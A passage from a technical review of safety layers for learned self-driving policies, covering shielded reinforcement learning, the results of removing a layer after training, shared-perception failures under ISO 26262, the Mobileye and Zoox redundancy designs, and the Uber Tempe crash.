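Here *d* is the distance between the car's planned position and the other road user's recorded position, and $d_{\text{col}}$ is the distance at which the penalty begins. If $d_{\text{col}}$ were 3 m, passing at 2 m would add 1 to the loss and passing at 4 m would add nothing. The penalty grows steadily as the gap shrinks, so training can move the path in the direction that reduces it. The drivable-area penalty, as written, does not change steadily because its map contains only ones and zeros. A small shift in the path usually leaves that penalty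 unchanged, so the software would have to blur the road's edge to give training a direction.

DriveSafer also guides its generative planner, DiffusionDrive, while the car drives. DiffusionDrive starts from typical trajectories blurred with random noise and removes the noise in two steps. DriveSafer then makes variations of the model's preferred trajectory, changing the heading and speed by 5% and shifting the path sideways by less than a metre, and adds the model's second and third choices. It scores all of these against a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and the car follows the safest. In effect, this is a trajectory selector whose candidates all come from one network.

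Sural and Rajkumar tested DriveSafer on 12,146 recorded scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark. They counted a catastrophic failure whenever the planned path hit something, left the drivable area or went in the wrong direction. DiffusionDrive failed in 653 scenes and DriveSafer in 340, a reduction of 48%. Nearly all of the improvement came from staying on the road. Scenes in which the car left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, while all other failures fell only from 205 to 186. The guidance uses a map, whereas DiffusionDrive plans from cameras and laser scans, so access to the map may explain much of the gain. The published results combine the penalties with the guidance, so they don't show how much the network itself learned.

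### Learning from a rule-based scorer

A recording of human driving contains one trajectory per scene, and it is usually a good one. A network that only imitates such recordings sees few examples of bad plans. NVIDIA's *End-to-End Driving at Scale with Hydra-MDP* describes a 2024 system that addressed this by learning from rule-based software as well as from people:

1. Software simulates driving decisions in the recorded scenes. It knows where every other road user went next, because the recording continues.
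2. Rules score the results for collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and time to collision.
3. The network trains on these scores and on the human's driving, so it learns the consequences of plans that no human driver tried.

NVIDIA says this gave the network a robust sense of safety from only about 100 hours of driving. Hydra-MDP won an end-to-end driving competition at the 2024 CVPR computer vision conference. NVIDIA also says the method improves on choosing a trajectory in a separate step after the network has finished, because the separate step loses information about the scene and training signals can't pass back through it.

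The scoring rules use the known future during training, but on the road the network has to predict it. The car therefore has only an estimate of the score the rules would give, and that estimate can be wrong in the same unfamiliar scenes as the rest of the network.

*SafeDrive* refines the estimate by predicting, for each candidate trajectory, the probability of avoiding each nearby road user at each moment, then multiplying the probabilities together. With ten road users, eight moments and a probability of 0.999 each time, the result is about 0.92. Engineers can look up which road user and which moment lowered a trajectory's score, which they couldn't tell from a single overall score.

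SafeDrive had collisions in only 61 of the 12,146 NAVSIM scenes. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test where the car's actions affect what happens next, its driving score was 66.8 out of 100. TFv6, which only imitates an expert driving program, scored about 95 on the same test. The two networks differ in too many ways for a fair comparison of methods, but a network can evidently do very well on recorded scenes and still drive poorly in a closed-loop test.

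### Which action gets the credit

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which is dangerous in a car. In Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, a learner without a safety layer almost always crashed or left the road during the first third of its simulated training. Keeping the layer active during training prevents this, but it complicates what the learner records.

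A learner normally records the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that followed. Suppose a car is approaching a queue of traffic too fast. The policy proposes throttle, the layer brakes instead, and the car stops safely and earns a reward of 5. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four ways to record this:

| What the learner records | What it learns |
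|---|---|
| Throttle, reward 5 | Throttle works well here |
| Throttle, reward 5 minus a penalty | Throttle works less well here |
| Braking, reward 5 | Braking works well here |
| Throttle with a penalty, and braking with reward 5 | Braking works well and throttle does not |

The first record pairs the throttle action with a result that braking produced. If this happens repeatedly, the policy may become more likely to accelerate toward queues. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, therefore advises training the critic, the part of the learner that estimates how good actions are, on the action the car carried out. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the fourth option, storing the rejected action with a large negative reward and the replacement with the reward it earned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding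 for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zoon, 2021) trained the learner with fabricated experiences or a modified loss, and both taught it to stop proposing unsafe actions. The tests were simple, with a simulated car on a straight road.

The first record is accurate if the layer will always be there, because proposing throttle then does lead to a safe stop and a reward of 5. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) accepts that the learner therefore never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the layer must stay on after training. The record becomes misleading when someone treats the policy as safe by itself.

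Even with a permanent layer, the learner loses information when the layer replaces different actions with the same one. Full throttle and light throttle may both become the same braking command and get the same reward, so the learner can't tell that light throttle was closer to the right action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty for triggering the layer improved learning in tests on a pendulum and a small simulated drone.

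### Training through the layer

Another approach builds the safety layer into the network as a differentiable last step, meaning that the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the policy's proposal would alter the final command. The algorithm can then use this to improve the proposal.

A layer that moves each unsafe command to the nearest safe one is usually differentiable, but it still causes aliasing, where different proposals produce the same final command. In the earlier red-light example, the guard required at least 40% braking, so the command *u* could not exceed −0.4. The car brakes at −0.4 whether the policy proposes 0.5 or, after some training, 0.4. Because the final command doesn't change, training provides no signal to keep lowering the proposal. Steering is unaffected as long as it stays within its own limit.

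Markgraf and colleagues compared this design with one that treats the layer as part of the environment. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable result is the same for both. In practice, aliasing hurt the built-in layer more. Adding a suitable penalty for corrections made it perform as well as the other design or better, depending on the task.

The system that Cao and colleagues published in June 2026 avoids the dead spot by blending the policy's action with a safe controller's action. Because the policy keeps a share of $1-\lambda$, a change in its proposal still changes what happens until $\lambda$ reaches 1. They set the safe controller's share with

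$$\lambda = \frac{e^{\,p(1-m)} - 1}{e^{\,p} - 1}$$

The safety margin *m* is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its edge. The number *p*, which the system learns along with the policy, controls how late the safe controller takes effect. With half the margin left, the safe controller's share is 27% if *p* is 2 but only 5% if *p* is 6. At the edge of the safe region, the safe controller takes over completely. Blending also reduces the random variation that a learner adds to its actions to explore, so the system explores less as danger increases.

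The benefit depended on the task. On a simulated drone, blending scored 741 with no safety violations, while a policy trained with abrupt switching scored 18 and averaged 50 violations. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, blending scored 478 and abrupt switching scored 385, with no violations for either. Abrupt switching did slightly better at regulating blood glucose. In another test, Cao and colleagues gave the policy a target 10 or 20 cm from where the safe controller tried to hold the cart. With abrupt switching, the policy stopped improving after about 20,000 steps and kept triggering the layer.

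Blending causes a problem in driving that these tasks mostly lack. If the policy steers left around an obstacle and the safe controller steers right, an even blend of the two drives straight into it. The full takeover at the edge of the safe region should still prevent the crash, but the car will have less room by then. A safe controller that only brakes would avoid this particular conflict.

### What happens when the layer is removed

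The clearest evidence for road driving comes from a simulated highway study at the Technical University of Munich, *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022). Wang turned drone recordings of German highways into 3,000 scenes of 40 seconds each. In each scene, a learned policy replaced one recorded car and tried to reach that car's destination. The safety layer made the smallest correction needed to keep a safe distance and obey the other traffic rules.

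Wang trained one policy without the layer and two with it. One of the two trained with the layer also lost points in proportion to the size of each correction. For example, it lost 50 points when the layer changed the acceleration by an amount equal to the car's maximum. The table shows how all three policies did in scenes not used in training.

| How the policy trained | Layer in the test | Collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal |
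|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the layer | Off | 3.07% | 0.70% | 83.36% |
| With the layer | On | 0% | 0% | 93.22% |
| With the layer | Removed | 29.27% | 18.85% | 47.74% |
| With the layer and a penalty | On | 0% | 0% | 88.11% |
| With the layer and a penalty | Removed | 4.33% | 0.34% | 89.95% |

When the layer was removed, the policy trained behind it without a penalty crashed nearly ten times as often as the policy trained without a layer. Wang explains that the policy had never encountered a risky situation. Adding the penalty eliminated most of this increase, and the policy also needed much smaller corrections while the layer was on. But it still crashed in 4.33% of scenes without the layer, so it had not fully learned the layer's safety rules.

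The other cars in these recordings couldn't react to the policy. In a second simulator, where they could, the policy trained without a layer reached its goal in 88% of scenes and had a collision rate of 0.89%. With the layer on, the two protected policies had no collisions, but the layer made them reach their goals less often, in 69% and 82% of scenes.

Wang and Althoff later built a layer that calculates every position other vehicles could reach while obeying traffic rules. A policy trained with this layer caused no collisions during training and learned much faster than one trained without it. The layer guarantees only that the car itself won't cause a crash. When random actions passed through the layer, 11.5% of scenes still ended in collisions, which Wang and Althoff attribute to the other vehicles. The layer also took 473 milliseconds on average, longer than the 400 milliseconds between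 plans. It would need faster software for use on the road, but it can already be used for training in simulation, which can be paused while the layer runs.

### Whether training behind a layer costs performance

A layer that blocks useful actions during training might leave the policy permanently worse. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not. They assume a perfect layer, one that stops every unsafe action and nothing else. The heart of the argument is short:

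1. Every action that gets through the layer is safe, so no policy running behind it can score higher than the best safe policy.
2. The best safe policy never proposes an unsafe action. The layer therefore never alters it, and it earns its full score.
3. The best score behind the layer is therefore the best safe score. Any learning method that reliably finds the best policy in ordinary problems will find one that achieves it here.

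This goes further than what Hsu and colleagues showed, which was that safety and performance could be separated, but not that ordinary training would separate them. Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot that drove around pillars or circled inside a wall. With a layer that checked each action by simulating what would follow, the robot had no safety violations during training, and its final scores matched or beat those of policies trained without a layer.

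The proof holds only if the same layer stays on after training. Behind a perfect layer, a policy that proposes unsafe actions can earn the same reward as a safe one, because the layer replaces those actions with safe ones. The reward therefore doesn't train the policy to avoid unsafe proposals, a weakness that Wang exposed by removing the layer.

Perfect layers are also hard to build. Oh and colleagues say the exact calculation doesn't scale beyond about six continuous variables. Their robot had more than 40 sensor readings, so they trained a network to approximate the calculation. Wang's highway layer used simpler rules, which may be one reason the policies reached so many fewer goals with it in traffic that could react. Another possible reason is that the policies had learned in traffic that couldn't react.

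### The case for relying on the learned policy

Tesla is the best-known company to have replaced hand-written driving rules with a single network. Nebot and Berrio Perez, outside researchers at the University of Sydney, explain the reasons for the shift. The number of possible traffic situations is effectively unlimited, so engineers can spend years adding rules for rare cases that people handle intuitively. A network trained on a large fleet's driving learns from far more situations than engineers could list. Each takeover by a supervising driver also gives engineers an example of a possible mistake, which they can use without labelling every frame by hand. Reinforcement learning can then reward wider margins and fewer takeovers, which may make the driving safer than the human examples.

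A fixed rule layer can't improve from this data until an engineer rewrites it, and meanwhile it can make good driving worse. The guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues added to TFv6 lowered its score on familiar routes, and Wang's layer kept many cars from reaching their goals. Defenders of the learned policy can also use Wang's results to argue that a policy trained with a safety layer may come to depend on it, whereas one trained alone has to learn to avoid crashes.

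The argument is strong against using rules to drive, but weaker against a layer that only prevents collisions. Such a layer doesn't need a rule for every odd situation, because it has to detect that the car is running out of room, whatever the reason. Reinforcement learning also needs hand-written rules, since someone has to decide how wide a safety margin earns a reward.

A car may still have a safety layer after its driving rules are replaced. Tesla fits automatic emergency braking to its cars, as the coming US standard will require. Describing Full Self-Driving version 12 as a single network doesn't establish whether the braking system runs on separate software or whether it can override the network. If it can, the car has a separate safety layer, though a very small one, and Tesla's practice is closer to its competitors' than that description suggests.

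People have also served as a safety layer, both in Tesla's supervised product and in its robotaxi pilot. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that the pilot began in Austin in June 2025 with a safety driver in the passenger seat and remote staff who could intervene. They also report strong early performance, but those results come from the network and its human supervisors together.

### The failures that remain

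Training reduces failures but doesn't eliminate them. SafeDrive's 61 collisions in 12,146 scenes are a good result on NAVSIM. However, each plan covers only about four seconds, so the scenes total roughly 13.5 hours, with a collision about every 13 minutes. The benchmark concentrates on difficult scenes, so the rate on an ordinary drive would be much lower, but it would have to be many thousands of times lower to match a careful human driver.

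Other training methods leave similar gaps. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) trained policies on 5,000 scenes each from the Waymo and nuPlan driving datasets and penalized them for every crash and every departure from the road. In some versions, a second network predicted how soon the next violation would come and passed the prediction to the policy. The lowest rates of leaving the road were still 9% on Waymo and 8% on nuPlan, compared with 2% and 1% for expert driving. The predictions helped some learning methods but hurt others, with one method's success rate on nuPlan falling from 92% to 74%.

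One problem with a penalty is that a policy will still risk a crash if the reward is high enough. Wang's policies earned 1,000 points for reaching the goal, lost 1,000 for a collision and lost 200 for running out of time. Suppose a risky merge gets the car to its goal unless it crashes, and the chance of a crash is *q*. Ignoring the smaller rewards, the merge is worth 1,000 − 2,000*q* points on average, which beats waiting until time runs out whenever *q* is below 60%. A much larger penalty would lower that threshold, but it could also produce a car that rarely merges. Keswani and Bhattacharyya note that safety penalties often make policies too cautious. A layer that blocks dangerous merges doesn't have to weigh the risk of a crash against arriving on time.

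Krasowski and colleagues list other ways that using rewards to teach safety can fail. The reward may omit something important, the policy may encounter situations unlike those in its training, or it may learn to stay safe while ignoring its task. Nebot and Berrio Perez are optimistic about learned driving, but they also acknowledge that poorly designed rewards and unrealistic simulations can limit the gains.

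These experiments used small research models, and a network trained on millions of hours of fleet data should fail far less often. The main disagreement is over how much less often. A manufacturer could investigate this by fitting an independent emergency brake and counting how often it stops a car that the network was about to crash, and how often it brakes unnecessarily. The manufacturer would have a good reason to remove the layer if the unnecessary stops caused more harm than the necessary ones prevented.

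## Whether shared perception defeats the safety layer

A safety layer that relies on the policy's perception can miss whatever the policy misses. If the policy fails to detect a cyclist and plans a path through them, a layer using the same list of objects will classify the path as clear. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one fault disables both the policy and the layer that should catch its errors. The dispute is over how often this happens and whether designers can share some information without creating this weakness.

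### How much a small overlap costs

Suppose the policy makes an unsafe proposal once every 10,000 hours and the checker misses one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, an unsafe proposal gets through once in 10 million hours. Engineers worry about rare shared faults because these make the failures no longer independent.

Now suppose that 2% of the unsafe proposals come from a perception fault that also blinds the checker. The rate at which unsafe proposals get through becomes

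$$r = \lambda\,[\,s + (1-s)\,m\,]$$

where λ is the rate of unsafe proposals, *s* is the share that blinds both halves, and *m* is the checker's miss rate for the rest. Out of every 100 unsafe proposals, about 2.1 now get through instead of 0.1, so the rate is about 21 times higher.

| Share that blinds both | Checker's miss rate for the rest | Hours between uncaught proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million |
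| 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 477,000 |
| 2% | 1 in 10,000 | 498,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 5 million |

Making the checker ten times better hardly helps, because it still misses the shared faults. To keep the rate within twice what it would be if failures were independent, the developer has to limit shared faults to about one in 1,000 unsafe proposals.

### Splitting a requirement under ISO 26262

Carmakers face the same problem under ISO 26262, the international standard for malfunctions in a car's electronics and software. The standard grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. It labels functions QM if they need only ordinary quality control.

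A large driving network is very hard to develop to ASIL D, so designers would like to develop the policy at QM and a small safety layer at ASIL D. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) describes such a design. Its main path produces a full, comfortable trajectory at QM. A safety path at ASIL D, with its own reduced perception and planning, provides a simpler trajectory as a fallback.

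ISO 26262 calls this split "decomposition" and allows it only between components that are sufficiently independent. Engineers test the independence with a dependent-failure analysis, looking for faults that could spread from one component to the other and for single causes that could disable both, such as a shared power supply, a shared input signal, heat, or an error in a software tool that built both.

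*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed its first eyes-off system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A further condition for earning a lower grade, according to the paper, is that each component must meet the original requirement by itself. A perception channel can't do that, because every channel sometimes misses an object, so even with three redundant channels, each one has to keep the original grade. A safety layer that reads the policy's object list is even further from meeting the condition, since it can't detect anything without the policy.

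A system can also pass a dependent-failure analysis and still fail to detect the cyclist. A network that runs exactly as its engineers built it, but doesn't recognise an unusual vehicle, has not malfunctioned in the sense of ISO 26262. Such shortcomings are covered by ISO 21448. Werling and colleagues say that technical measures can often stop hardware and software faults from affecting several components. Designers can reduce shared weaknesses in performance by using different types of sensor, but can't eliminate them.

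### Sharing some outputs and not others

Most joined designs let the safety layer use only part of what the policy computes. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) tries to prove which parts are safe to share.

Their safety layer has its own obstacle detector, which groups lidar points by geometry and uses no neural network. An obstacle at distance *x* is certain to be detected if its height *y* satisfies

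$$y \ge kx + b$$

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of 0.02 for *k* and 0.1 m for *b*, the detector is sure to find an obstacle 0.7 m tall from 30 m away. With the braking and delay of the earlier examples, a car can stop in that distance from about 17 m/s. It would be sure to find an obstacle only 0.3 m tall, perhaps a person lying in the road, from just 10 m away, which limits the car to about 9 m/s. Few perception systems come with a guarantee this explicit.

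The layer may also read some of the policy's outputs. Bansal and colleagues draw the driving software as a graph whose arrows show which function depends on which, then ask how each function relates to the policy's obstacle detector:

- If neither feeds the other, as with lane detection, the layer may use the output.
- If the function feeds the obstacle detector, the layer may not use it, because a single fault could then corrupt the policy's detector and the layer's.
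- If the function depends on the obstacle detector, as a planner does, the proof leaves it out, because feeding its output back would create a loop.

Lane information reduces the layer's unnecessary braking. The layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away. In simulations by Bansal and colleagues where the policy missed an obstacle in a neighbouring lane, the car finished its route in one run out of ten without lane information and in seven out of ten with it. When the missed obstacle was in the car's own lane, the policy alone crashed in all ten runs, and the car never crashed with either version of the layer. The obstacles were all stationary, the sensors worked perfectly, and the lane estimates were assumed to be correct.

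The definition of independence is the weak point because it covers only whether one function feeds the other, and leaves out whether both depend on a common source. In the test, one network performed both lane detection and obstacle detection from the same camera and lidar inputs, so glare or an unfamiliar road surface could corrupt both at once.

Bansal and colleagues answer that a car with wrong lane estimates, like one with failed brakes, is unsafe anyway, and that nobody claims a layer of this kind covers that failure. They also calculate what happens when the lane and obstacle estimates are both wrong, and call the added risk marginal, but their formula doesn't guarantee that it is. Suppose a lane error causes a crash by itself 20% of the time, an uncaught obstacle error does so 90% of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. With both errors present, the chance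 of a crash is 92% without a layer, 20% with a layer that ignores the policy's lane estimates, and 56% with one that uses them.

The guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues added to a driving network shares far more with the network, since it uses only that network's inputs and outputs. It still has some independence because its radar-only search processes the data differently. In one simulated case, the network mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated, but the radar search stopped the car. The network uses the same radar, so if that sensor failed, both would lose its data.

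### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

Mobileye goes further and separates the sensors into two channels, one for cameras and one for radar and lidar. Each channel must detect everything and build a full model of the scene. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* contrasts this with the usual design, in which cameras, radar and lidar each detect some things and software merges the results into a single model.

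Mobileye also needs a rule for combining systems that disagree. A majority vote works for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to brake, but it fails if three systems propose turning left, turning right and going straight. Mobileye's account of its 2024 lectures describes a replacement with three roles. The primary and the fallback are complete driving systems that each propose a trajectory. The guardian only checks whether the primary's trajectory is valid. If it is, the car follows it, and otherwise the car follows the fallback's.

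For a braking decision, the camera could be the primary, radar the guardian and lidar the fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car does what they indicate, and if they disagree, the car follows lidar, which amounts to a majority vote. Braking whenever any one sensor signals a hazard would miss fewer real ones but would triple unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*.

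Slides from Mobileye state the mathematical claim. If each system fails with a probability of at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability of order ε². The reason is that the car goes wrong only if two systems do:

1. The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it.
2. The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too.
3. The primary is right, the guardian rejects it by mistake, and the fallback is wrong.

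Each case has a probability of about ε², so the total is about 3ε². If each system fails once in 10,000 hours, the combination fails about once in 33 million hours.

Mobileye's earlier version of the argument allowed for some correlation between the systems' errors. In their 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed only that two systems miss something together at most *c* times as often as independent systems would, which gives a bound of 3*c*ε². They argued that the errors of some pairs of sensors are uncorrelated, which would keep *c* close to 1. The opening example, with its 2% of shared faults, corresponds to a *c* of about 21, and the bound then allows a failure every 1.6 million hours. The guarantee therefore depends on *c*, which a developer can't derive from the theorem.

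### Zoox's collision-avoidance system

Zoox, which builds and operates its own robotaxis, uses one main driving system with a separate collision check. In its safety case, Zoox (2026) describes this as an independent check that uses "its own perception and algorithms" to decide whether the planned trajectory is safe or whether to intervene.

According to a Zoox job posting, *Software Engineer* (2026), the collision-avoidance system uses raw sensor data to look for obstacles along the vehicle's intended path, with both interpretable geometric algorithms and deep learning. It therefore shares the sensors and the plan with the main system, but not the software that turns sensor data into objects. Its geometric part resembles the lidar detector of Bansal and colleagues. Its learned part could still share blind spots with the main system if both were trained on the same recordings.

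A recall shows the kind of fault that separate perception might catch. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, says that a Zoox vehicle that is stopped or barely moving could, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. A second perception system could prevent this if the sensors still had a view of the person, but both systems would miss someone in a blind spot.

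Zoox applies the ISO 26262 process to its sensors, computers, actuator controllers and firmware. It judges the driving itself by estimating the miles between collisions, injuries and deaths. As The Next Web (2026) notes, the company doesn't reveal its fleet's current figure. It also doesn't say in the safety case how often the collision check misses a hazard that the main system has missed.

### What separate sensors still have in common

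Defenders of joined designs reply that complete independence doesn't exist, so a second set of sensors adds less safety than multiplying the failure probabilities suggests. Werling and colleagues favour redundancy, but they give good examples of shared weaknesses. Radar and lidar work on different principles, but the software for both can struggle to tell a stationary object from the background, so both may miss a stopped car. A car that loses its steering may rely on its brakes to stop safely, but neither works well on an icy road.

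Werling and colleagues' example of a redundant system also contains shared parts. Radar, camera and lidar channels each decide whether to brake, and the car brakes if at least two agree. But all three channels rely on the same reading of the car's speed and the same lane estimate, which comes from a camera and a map. The example omits errors in both inputs for simplicity. On the road, a wrong speed reading could make all three channels underestimate the stopping distance.

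Bad weather degrades several sensors at once, though not equally. Waymo says radar can detect objects when heavy rain, fog or dust obscures the cameras' view, and that maps are especially helpful in poor visibility. If the policy and the checker both rely on the map in those conditions, an outdated map does the most harm when the sensors are least able to correct it. Separate power supplies are easier to arrange. Shared design assumptions are probably the hardest overlap to find, because two teams at one company may assume the same minimum tire grip without discussing it.

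This reply is right about the theorem but doesn't justify sharing more perception. Separate sensors that fail together in fog still catch errors on clear days, whereas a safety layer that shares the driving policy's object list can't detect objects missing from that list in any weather.

### Measuring how often errors coincide

The ordinary tests that make redundancy attractive are poor at detecting correlated failures. In another example from Werling and colleagues, with made-up figures, three sensors face 1,000 pedestrian encounters and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. If the failures are independent and two sensors must agree before the car brakes, the estimated chance of failing to brake is 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the whole car to the same standard would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, so the redundant design seems to need only a hundredth of the testing.

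Suppose, however, that some condition blinds two of the sensors together in one encounter in 10,000. The true failure rate is then about ten times the estimate, but the condition has a 90% chance of not appearing in the 1,000 encounters. Testers would need about 30,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Much of the reduction in testing therefore depends on an assumption that the smaller test can't check.

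BMW's team looks for such conditions. Experts list the factors that might affect each sensor, such as an object's size or the colour of lane markings. Test drivers then vary these factors on a track with dummy targets, and engineers calculate which ones matter. Even a weak factor goes into the risk model if it affects several redundant channels. Werling and colleagues report that sensor performance depends strongly on the scenario, which itself makes errors coincide. The numbers in their examples are only illustrative, so they don't show how large the effect is.

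The most direct way to measure the overlap would be to collect every scene in which the policy missed a hazard and count how many the checker missed too. If the checker missed 2% of them, it would take about 150 scenes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one shared miss. Zoox had driven 3 million miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). At an assumed average of 25 mph, that is 120,000 hours, which would yield only 12 scenes at the opening example's rate of one unsafe proposal per 10,000 hours.

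Developers therefore have to rely heavily on simulation and staged tests. Zoox uses closed courses for some scenes because synthetic simulation doesn't reproduce them accurately enough to test perception. That limitation matters here because a simulator that gets fog or reflections wrong will also get the overlap between sensors wrong.

### Which kinds of sharing cost most

Sharing perception reduces the safety layer's independence the most, because an object that perception misses is absent from both the policy's plan and the check on that plan. GM's guardrails carry this risk because they use the decoded tracks and map. The risk depends on how the layer uses the shared information, though. If the layer has its own detector and brakes for anything that *either* detector reports, the policy's misses don't reduce what the layer can detect, but false alarms increase. Bansal and colleagues instead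 use lane estimates to dismiss obstacles that the layer has itself detected, so a wrong estimate can make the layer ignore a real hazard.

Sharing training data can be nearly as harmful as sharing perception when the checker is a neural network, and a diagram of the car's software doesn't show it. The collision monitor that Xiong and colleagues built, for example, was much weaker on new drives. BMW's framework calls for training the radar, lidar and camera networks on separately collected datasets, and for checking the training tools for errors. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) avoids the problem for its backup by pairing AI perception with a simpler path that uses no AI.

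Sharing the network's confidence with the safety layer is less risky than sharing its perception, provided that confidence can only make the layer stricter. If the network is confident but wrong, the layer then keeps its normal margins, whereas Borquez and Fisac's racing filter would loosen them.

Sharing the planned path weakens the safety layer least. The path describes what the car is about to do, which any checker has to know, and it remains accurate even if the policy has perceived the scene incorrectly. Sharing it becomes risky only when the layer treats the path as evidence that the policy has detected something, as the guard does when it narrows its corridor for a path that bends. If the path bends for some other reason, the guard may ignore an obstacle that the car is about to clip.

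## When the policy and the safety layer work against each other

A policy and a safety layer can both perceive the road correctly and still get in each other's way. The layer may brake while the policy is steering round an obstacle, or hand back a car that the policy immediately drives into trouble again. A coherent combination avoids this. Engineers can check coherence by testing for four properties:

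- The car never carries out an unsafe command. This includes commands that come from mixing two safe ones.
- After an intervention, the policy gets control back in a state it can drive from. If another intervention often follows within a few seconds, the handover is failing.
- Control does not cycle between the two. Engineers can count handovers per minute.
- The car still makes progress. Engineers can compare journey times with and without the layer, and count the stops from which the car can't restart by itself.

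The all-time safety theorem covers only the first property, so a car that never moves again satisfies it. The guard on TFv6 had a milder form of this problem. Timeouts increased, and the car stopped completely whenever no permitted command let it continue.

### A van 20 metres ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s behind a bus. The bus changes lanes and reveals a van parked partly in the car's lane, 20 m ahead. The policy plans to steer round the van, and the space beside it is clear. After a delay of 0.3 s, the car has about a second to move 1 m sideways. That takes a sideways acceleration of about 3.7 m/s², which is a sharp swerve but well within the grip of a dry road.

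The safety layer checks only the strip of road straight ahead. The car needs 23.25 m to stop and has only 20 m, so the layer brakes at 6 m/s². If the layer also holds the wheel straight, the car hits the van at about 6 m/s (22 km/h), whereas the policy's plan would have missed it.

The result is better if the layer controls only the brakes and the policy keeps steering, but braking and steering share the same tyre grip. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total, braking at 6 m/s² leaves $\sqrt{8^2 - 6^2} \approx 5.3$ m/s² for steering, which is enough for the swerve. On a wet road that provides only 6 m/s², the same braking leaves nothing for steering, and the car slides straight on.

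The policy also replans while the layer is braking. Half a second after the brakes come on, the car is travelling at 12 m/s, 8.75 m from the van. In recordings of human driving, a car braking hard behind a stationary vehicle is usually about to stop, so a policy trained on them may drop the swerve and plan to stop too. Stopping from 12 m/s takes 12 m, so the new plan fails as well. If the policy instead keeps to the swerve, the strip ahead clears, the layer releases the brakes and the car gets past, but the driver behind still has to react to a sudden, needless slowdown.

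A layer that receives the planned path can check the road along it and not brake if it is clear. This removes the conflict, but the car's safety now depends on the swerve. At 20 m, braking can no longer prevent a collision, so the layer has no backup if the policy has misjudged the van's width or abandons the swerve one cycle later.

The theorem requires a fallback that would still work after the approved action, but braking in a straight line would not work here. The layer would have to check the swerve against its own perception, store it, and carry it out itself if the policy stopped following it. A layer that can only brake has to prevent the situation instead, for example by keeping the car slow enough behind the bus to stop for anything the bus blocks from view.

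### The cost of false alarms

Even a very accurate safety layer will sometimes brake needlessly, because it makes so many checks. At ten checks a second, it makes 36,000 an hour. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly reporting danger, the car brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have about 360 needless brakings a day in total.

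Real emergencies are much rarer. If the policy makes one unsafe proposal every 10,000 hours, as in the earlier example of shared failures, there are about 360 needless brakings for every necessary one. The two would be equally common only if the safety layer braked needlessly on just one check in 360 million.

The safety layer can wait for a second check before braking, which takes 0.1 s, or 1.5 m of travel at 15 m/s. If errors were independent, two wrong checks in a row would occur only about once in 28 million hours, but they are more frequent than that because errors tend to repeat. A bridge that looks like a stopped lorry in one radar reading will probably look like one in the next. Designers therefore wait longer, require different sensors to agree, or turn the braking off in conditions where false alarms are common. Each of these measures also delays or prevents some necessary braking.

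### Uber's one-second wait

Uber's test cars waited a full second. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of them, a modified Volvo SUV with a safety driver aboard, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did before the impact:

1. At 5.6 seconds before impact, radar detected her. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each change discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the software never worked out that she was crossing.
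2. At 1.5 seconds, she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer round her to the right.
3. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted that she would be fully in the car's path. The swerve was no longer possible. The software recognised an emergency and began "action suppression", a one-second period in which it held off braking while it verified the hazard or the safety driver took over. It gave the driver no alert.
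4. At 0.2 seconds, the second was up. The braking that Uber allowed could not prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gently.

The safety driver, who had been looking down, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms. The software was a chain of modules rather than an end-to-end model, but the danger in step 2 applies to any layer that checks a planned path. A layer that held off braking because the planned path went around her would have lost 0.3 seconds before that plan failed.

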